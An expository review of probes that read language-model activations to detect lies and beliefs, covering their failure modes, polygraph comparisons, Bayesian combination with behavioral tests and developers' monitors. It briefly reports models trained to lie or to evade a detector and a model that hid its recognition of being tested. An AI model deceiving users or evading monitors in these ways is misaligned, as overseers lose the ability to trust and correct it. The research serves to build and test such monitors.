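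The purpose of a measurement can change which answers count as correct. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They count a falsehood told in character as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. An investigator who wants to know whether a model set out to deceive someone would label the same reply as honest role-play, so a probe that flagged it would be wrong for that purpose.

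This view seems correct about what to measure and how much error to tolerate. But someone who cares about behavior may still be better served by an activation-derived measure. For example, a hospital that cares only about whether a model's advice is right should use a probe if the probe predicts wrong advice better than the model's stated confidence does.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's doubts about truth probes

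The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued in earlier work that there was still no lie detector for language models. They assumed for the sake of argument that models have beliefs, then examined two ways of training a probe to find them.

One way to build a truth probe is to train it on statements labeled true or false. The influential datasets by Azaria and Mitchell included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated statements.

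The other way, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It was an attempt by Burns and colleagues to find beliefs through their logical consistency. The researcher pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe to minimize

loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probe's score for the statement and p₋ its score for the negation. The first term penalizes scores that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that avoids the issue by giving 0.5 to both.

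Properties other than truth can give a probe zero loss. Suppose most people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that detects popular belief gives that statement a 1 and its negation a 0, so the loss is (1 − 1 − 0)² + 0² = 0. A probe that detects the word "not" can also reach zero. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes with this loss on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The probes reached low losses, but their accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is chance.

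More generally, researchers can label a statement as true or false only if they are sure which it is. But statements that nobody disputes tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online or accepted by scientists, and a probe could learn any of these instead of truth. The statements that would show which property the probe had learned are often disputed ones, such as "humans have free will". Researchers can't label these statements, though they may most want to ask about them.

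Haller and colleagues' retrained probes handled negation well, which answers the experiment but leaves the general argument standing. Von Klinski and colleagues offer a broader reply. They tested eight earlier probes, then built a new one after working out what the others might be detecting. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with four of the probes shown:

| What the probe trained on | Truth and falsehood under different prompts | Both under the character's prompt | Compliance test |
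|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts following an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe: facts in a chat, plus forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first column of results, true replies came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt the model had received. In the second column, both replies follow the character's prompt, which removes that clue. In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong one is "[11]". Most of the earlier probes scored close to zero on this test, so they were ranking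 answers by whether they followed the instruction.

The new probe's training included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience, so its perfect compliance score is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the character's prompt is more impressive because it had not trained on those characters.

This shows that researchers can remove a rival explanation once they have thought of it. Levinstein and Herrmann worried about the explanations nobody has thought of, and von Klinski and colleagues found a sign of them. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two others but only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt, so something those tests didn't cover was affecting its scores.

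### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** What the probe decodes should be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know about.
- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs should be consistent. A model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" should strongly disbelieve the negation, and rewording a statement should make little difference.
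- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it decides what to write.

All four requirements can be met to different degrees. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why models do so well. Similarly, someone learning an unknown language without a dictionary has to assume that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, as the two failed methods showed.

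Uniformity is the easiest requirement to dispute. A network might track truth with a different mechanism for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that such a network would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation that researchers could find and apply to new subjects. Someone who defines belief by dispositions will reply that the lack of a single representation is a problem for researchers and has no bearing on whether the model believes anything. That reply seems right, and Herrmann and Levinstein largely concede it by calling uniformity a pragmatic requirement.

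Use is the hardest to test. With grammar, a researcher can edit the representation of "People" from plural to singular and check that the model now predicts "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect on output, because how a model uses it depends on the model's goal, and true beliefs are as useful to a deceptive model as to an honest one. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether editing a belief leads to worse decisions. For example, if a researcher edits the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, the model might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain.

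When the two measures disagree, these standards are a reason not to trust a probe just because it is accurate. They also allow that neither measure may be right about what the model believes. If nothing in the network comes close to meeting the standards, Herrmann and Levinstein think it isn't very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

### The polygraph as a precedent

Polygraph testing is an earlier attempt to trust the body over what someone says. A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while a person answers questions. A 2003 review by the US National Research Council concluded that, among people not trained to beat the test, polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident much better than chance but far from perfectly.

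The polygraph's basic weakness is poor discriminant validity. No bodily response is unique to lying, and an honest person may sweat for fear of not being believed. The problem is worse when liars are rare. The Council gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A fairly accurate test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 loyal employees. A probe that monitors millions of mostly honest conversations would have the same problem.

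The polygraph analogy fails in ways that favor probes. Activations are steps in the computation that produces the answer, whereas sweating is a side effect of lying. Unlike a polygraph examiner, a researcher can also repeat a question with one word changed, on a model that has no memory of the first attempt, or alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

The polygraph analogy also fails in two ways that favor the polygraph. First, an examiner can usually assume that a person has one set of beliefs, while a model can play a flat-earther in one conversation and an astronomer in the next. Second, people can try to beat a polygraph, but they can't directly retrain their nervous systems against it, and researchers can do something close to that with a model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned to evade the detector, and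 recommends using the detector together with other checks.

### An order of checks

It makes sense to check whether the measures really disagree before deciding which to believe. In the order below, easy checks come first and the intervention comes last, because its result is hard to interpret if the probe is unreliable or measures the wrong thing.

| Check | How to do it | What a problem implies |
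|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Reword the questions, and retrain the probe on different examples | The conflict may be noise, so take more measurements |
| Threshold | Compare how well both scores rank items, before comparing yes–no verdicts | Reset the threshold, which may remove the conflict |
| Training labels | Test the probe where its intended label and a rival label differ | If the probe follows the rival, discount it |
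| Surface cues | Predict the same labels from the text alone | If text does as well, the probe is not evidence of anything hidden |
| Effect of asking | Read the activations before the question, and after an unrelated question | The two scores may describe different moments |
| Use | Change the activations along the probe's direction | If behavior doesn't change, the model may not use what the probe reads |

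Reliability matters for both scores. If small changes in a prompt's wording change the model's answer, the model may have no consistent behavior for the probe score to conflict with.

The threshold can be wrong in a probe as well as in a model's answers. On the models trained to lie, Cooney and colleagues' first probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. It ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, did not suit the new material. The researchers also rechecked a well-known earlier result, in which a probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. When the measures conflict and the model's answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues' distinction between miscalibrated, concealed and absent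 verdicts shows whether a new threshold could help.

Training labels that could fit more than one trait, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, need test cases that tell those traits apart. The compliance test is a good example. Labels for a confidence probe might also fit the model's readiness to commit to an answer, so the test cases should include wrong answers that the model states firmly.

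A text-only baseline is the usual check for surface cues. On the logic problems where Villuri and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964, a measure of how many words the conclusion shared with the premises scored 0.759, and a separate network that only encodes text scored 0.642. The answer could therefore be partly predicted from the text alone, but the probe also used other information.

Asking a model about its state can change its activations, as the mood study found, so a reading taken after the question isn't grounds for rejecting one taken before it.

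In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a small example of an intervention, which they describe as preliminary. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a feature linked to refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

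This is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge and that the feature was blocking its use. It is weaker evidence that the model was deliberately giving wrong answers, because a model that recognized the right option and always avoided it would score close to zero, and 48.1% is about what guessing would give.

If the two measures still disagree after all these checks, the probe is better evidence of what information the model has, while the behavioral test better predicts what the model will do with it in similar situations.

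### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' theorem

In practice, checks rarely settle a disagreement this clearly, and a decision may have to rest on two imperfect tests. Suppose we use a probe and a behavioral test to check whether a model is deceiving a user. The probe detects 90% of deceptive conversations and falsely flags 10% of honest ones. The behavioral test detects 60% of deceptive conversations and falsely flags 5% of honest ones. The probe flags a particular conversation, but the behavioral test does not.

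Bayes' theorem tells us how to combine the results with the probability we started from, the prior. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = prior odds × (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.95)

The first fraction compares how often the probe is positive in deceptive and honest conversations. The second does the same for a negative result on the behavioral test, which occurs in 40% of deceptive conversations and 95% of honest ones. Together they multiply the odds of deception by about 3.8.

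If 5% of conversations are deceptive, a conversation that the probe flags as deceptive but the behavioral test does not has about a 17% chance of being deceptive. In 1,000 such conversations, 18 deceptive ones and about 90 honest ones would produce this pair of results. If half of all conversations are deceptive, the chance is about 79%. The behavioral test is therefore more likely to be right when fewer than about 21% of conversations are deceptive, and the probe is more likely to be right above that rate.

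In the opposite conflict, a negative probe and a positive behavioral test together raise a prior of 5% to about 7% and a prior of 50% to 57%. The behavioral test misses many cases, but its positive results are stronger evidence than the probe's because fewer of them are false.

These two tests would disagree in 15% of conversations when deception is rare (5%) and in 28% when it is common (50%), even though both measure the same trait. Moderate disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a probe and a behavioral test measure different things.

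The calculation assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful if, for example, both react to an evasive tone. Take the extreme case in which the probe also flags every conversation that the behavioral test flags, rightly or wrongly. The error rates of each test stay the same, but the combined results change. With a prior of 5%, these are the probabilities of deception:

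| | Both positive | Only the probe positive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 85% | 17% |
| Overlapping errors | 39% | 24% |

If the two tests' errors overlap, a disagreement between them is somewhat more worrying, but the overlap matters more when they agree. When both tests flag deception, the result looks almost conclusive if their errors are independent, but deception is less likely than not if the errors overlap. The only way to find out which applies is to run both tests on conversations already known to be deceptive or honest and count how often both are wrong together, because the tests' separate error rates don't show whether their errors overlap.

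Those error rates also have to hold for the kind of deception being tested for. Cooney and colleagues' first probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on trained liars. A probe with that accuracy would detect only 14% of cases if its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. A positive probe result and a negative behavioral test would then lower the probability of deception from 5% to 3%.

### Whether to keep both measures

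Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a measure improves a prediction beyond what other measures already provide. This is the natural way to decide whether to keep both a probe and a behavioral test. In the table above, the chance of deception given a probe alarm alone is 32%. If the two measures' errors are independent, adding the behavioral test splits those alarms into a group with an 85% chance of deception and a group with a 17% chance, which is very useful. If their errors overlap, the groups are at 39% and 24%, and the behavioral test may not be worth adding.

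With scores instead of yes–no verdicts, the researcher can fit

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × behavioral score + c × probe score

and check whether it predicts new cases better than the same equation without the probe. The researcher should then repeat the comparison leaving out the behavioral score. The outcome has to come from somewhere else, such as an expert's verdict on the facts. If it comes from the model's own answers, the behavioral score has an unfair advantage.

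Liu and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on science questions by taking a weighted average of the two scores, and each score added some information. Because a probe is trained on labeled examples, a fair test should also fit the behavioral score to those examples before measuring what the probe adds.

Behavioral measures can add to other methods too. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude give a short safety assessment of each conversation after replying. With Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This second result is the evidence of incremental validity, because a measure that only agreed with the classifier would be worth keeping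 mainly for its low cost.

### How far developers rely on internal monitors

Developers have grown more interested in internal measures because they expect behavioral ones to get worse. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as the model writes down less of its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

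The team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic now builds monitors for deployed models on tools that translate activations into text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how one of these tools contributed to the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The tool turned up cases in which the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers then checked the tool's translations against other methods, such as changing the prompt.

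Lindsey is similarly cautious and does not consider the monitors reliable enough yet to be a main line of defense. This view is closer to Cooney and colleagues' weak hope than to their strong one. An alarm is a good reason to investigate a model, but the lack of one is not enough to clear it.
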